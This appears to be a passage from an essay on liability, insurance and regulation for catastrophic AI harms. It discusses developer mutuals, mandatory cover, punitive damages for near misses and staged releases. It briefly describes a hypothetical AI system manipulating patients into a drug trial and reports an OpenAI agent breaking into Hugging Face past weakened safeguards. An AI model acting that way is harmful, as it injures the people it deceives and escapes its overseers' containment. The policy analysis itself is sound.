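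A mutual insurer owned by the leading developers would have more influence over safety. American nuclear operators own one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which has helped the industry to police itself. If five developers formed a mutual, each might bear a fifth of the cost of a rival's disaster, so they would have more reason to watch each other than members of a pool of 1,000 travel companies would. They could also fund safety research together. The mutual would be least reliable if one weakness affected every developer's models, because all its members would make claims at the same time.

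Trout doubts that developers will form a mutual without pressure. His proposed law would require a few leading developers to each carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, including attacks on critical infrastructure and failures caused by widespread use of agents. They could not meet this requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent. After talking with insurers, Trout expects some to offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, but he expects the market to fail much above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage a mutual, and threaten to make insurers share the risk through a joint association if developers didn't create one.

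A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay $2 billion itself, so Trout's case for this law depends more on what a specialised insurer would do than on developers' inability to pay. The insurer might investigate dangers that developers neglect because they are overconfident or rushing to win customers. If it did this badly, the insurance could make developers less careful by covering a loss they could have borne themselves.

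The law would also leave a gap. A model fault that cost 1,000 deployers a total of $50 million could fall under the exclusion in their insurance policies and still be far too small to count as a catastrophe. Unless developers were liable for such faults, the losses would stay with deployers and the people they harm.

### Harms larger than any company can pay for

Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and its model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 trillion disaster. A precaution that costs $1 billion a year would halve that chance, reducing expected harm by $2.5 billion a year. But the developer's expected payments would fall by only $250 million a year, because it can't lose more than it owns, even if the damages were raised to $50 trillion.

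A $9 million policy can solve the travel company's smaller version of this problem, but no insurer could supply the missing $4.5 trillion. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and expects such unlikely disasters to have little effect on premiums because they would bankrupt the insurer too. After a bad enough catastrophe, there might be no working court in which to sue.

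Weil's answer is punitive damages for near misses. In one of his examples, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The developer would compensate those patients and also pay punitive damages for the risk that a similar system with more ambitious aims would have done far more harm.

How well extra damages in near-miss cases can deter disasters depends on how often near misses happen. If there were 1,000 near misses for every $5 trillion disaster, courts could add $5 billion to the damages in each case, which the developer could pay. If there were only ten, courts would have to add $500 billion, which would exhaust the developer's assets. Weil uses the same two ratios and concedes that with only ten near misses per disaster, liability would probably not deter the most extreme risks.

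Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened. When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, it affected no customer data, so the ordinary damages might be small. Weil thinks the gravest scenarios would involve the same weakened safeguards and failed containment that led to that breach. But a judge would still need some basis for choosing between a $10 million award and a $10 billion one. The prospect of the larger award would also give developers a strong reason to keep near misses secret.

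### What control in advance can still do

A rule that required the $1 billion precaution would work even though the developer could never pay for the disaster. This is the main advantage of advance controls over any form of damages or insurance. Weil accepts that if warnings prove rare, governments may need to approve advanced models before release, as they do with drugs. But he is sceptical of detailed safety rules because nobody yet knows which precautions would be enough for more powerful models.

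Developers' own controls can help prevent such failures, as when Anthropic restricted access to its strongest hacking model. But the developer in the example bears only a tenth of the possible harm, so it may release a model that a public body would withhold. Someone outside the company needs the power to check its decision.

Developer controls can also reduce the correlation between deployers' failures. A developer could release each update to 50 of its 1,000 deployers before the rest, which no deployer could arrange alone. A fault that would have caused 320 leaks might then cause about 16 before the developer withdrew the update. A staged release would not catch a fault that stayed hidden until everyone had the update, so developers would still need a quick way to restore an earlier version.

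Britain's Critical Third Parties regime is a legal model for supervising shared suppliers. It grew out of concern that many financial firms depended on the same few cloud companies. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified a similar danger in AI, and the regime is expected to cover major AI developers too. The regime exists to protect the financial system, but a travel company that used the same AI model as a bank would also benefit if regulators made the developer fix a fault in it.

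None of this works as well for models that anyone can download. If a serious fault turns up in one, the developer can publish a corrected version, but every deployer has to install it, and some won't. The developer's best chance to prevent a shared failure is before it releases the weights.
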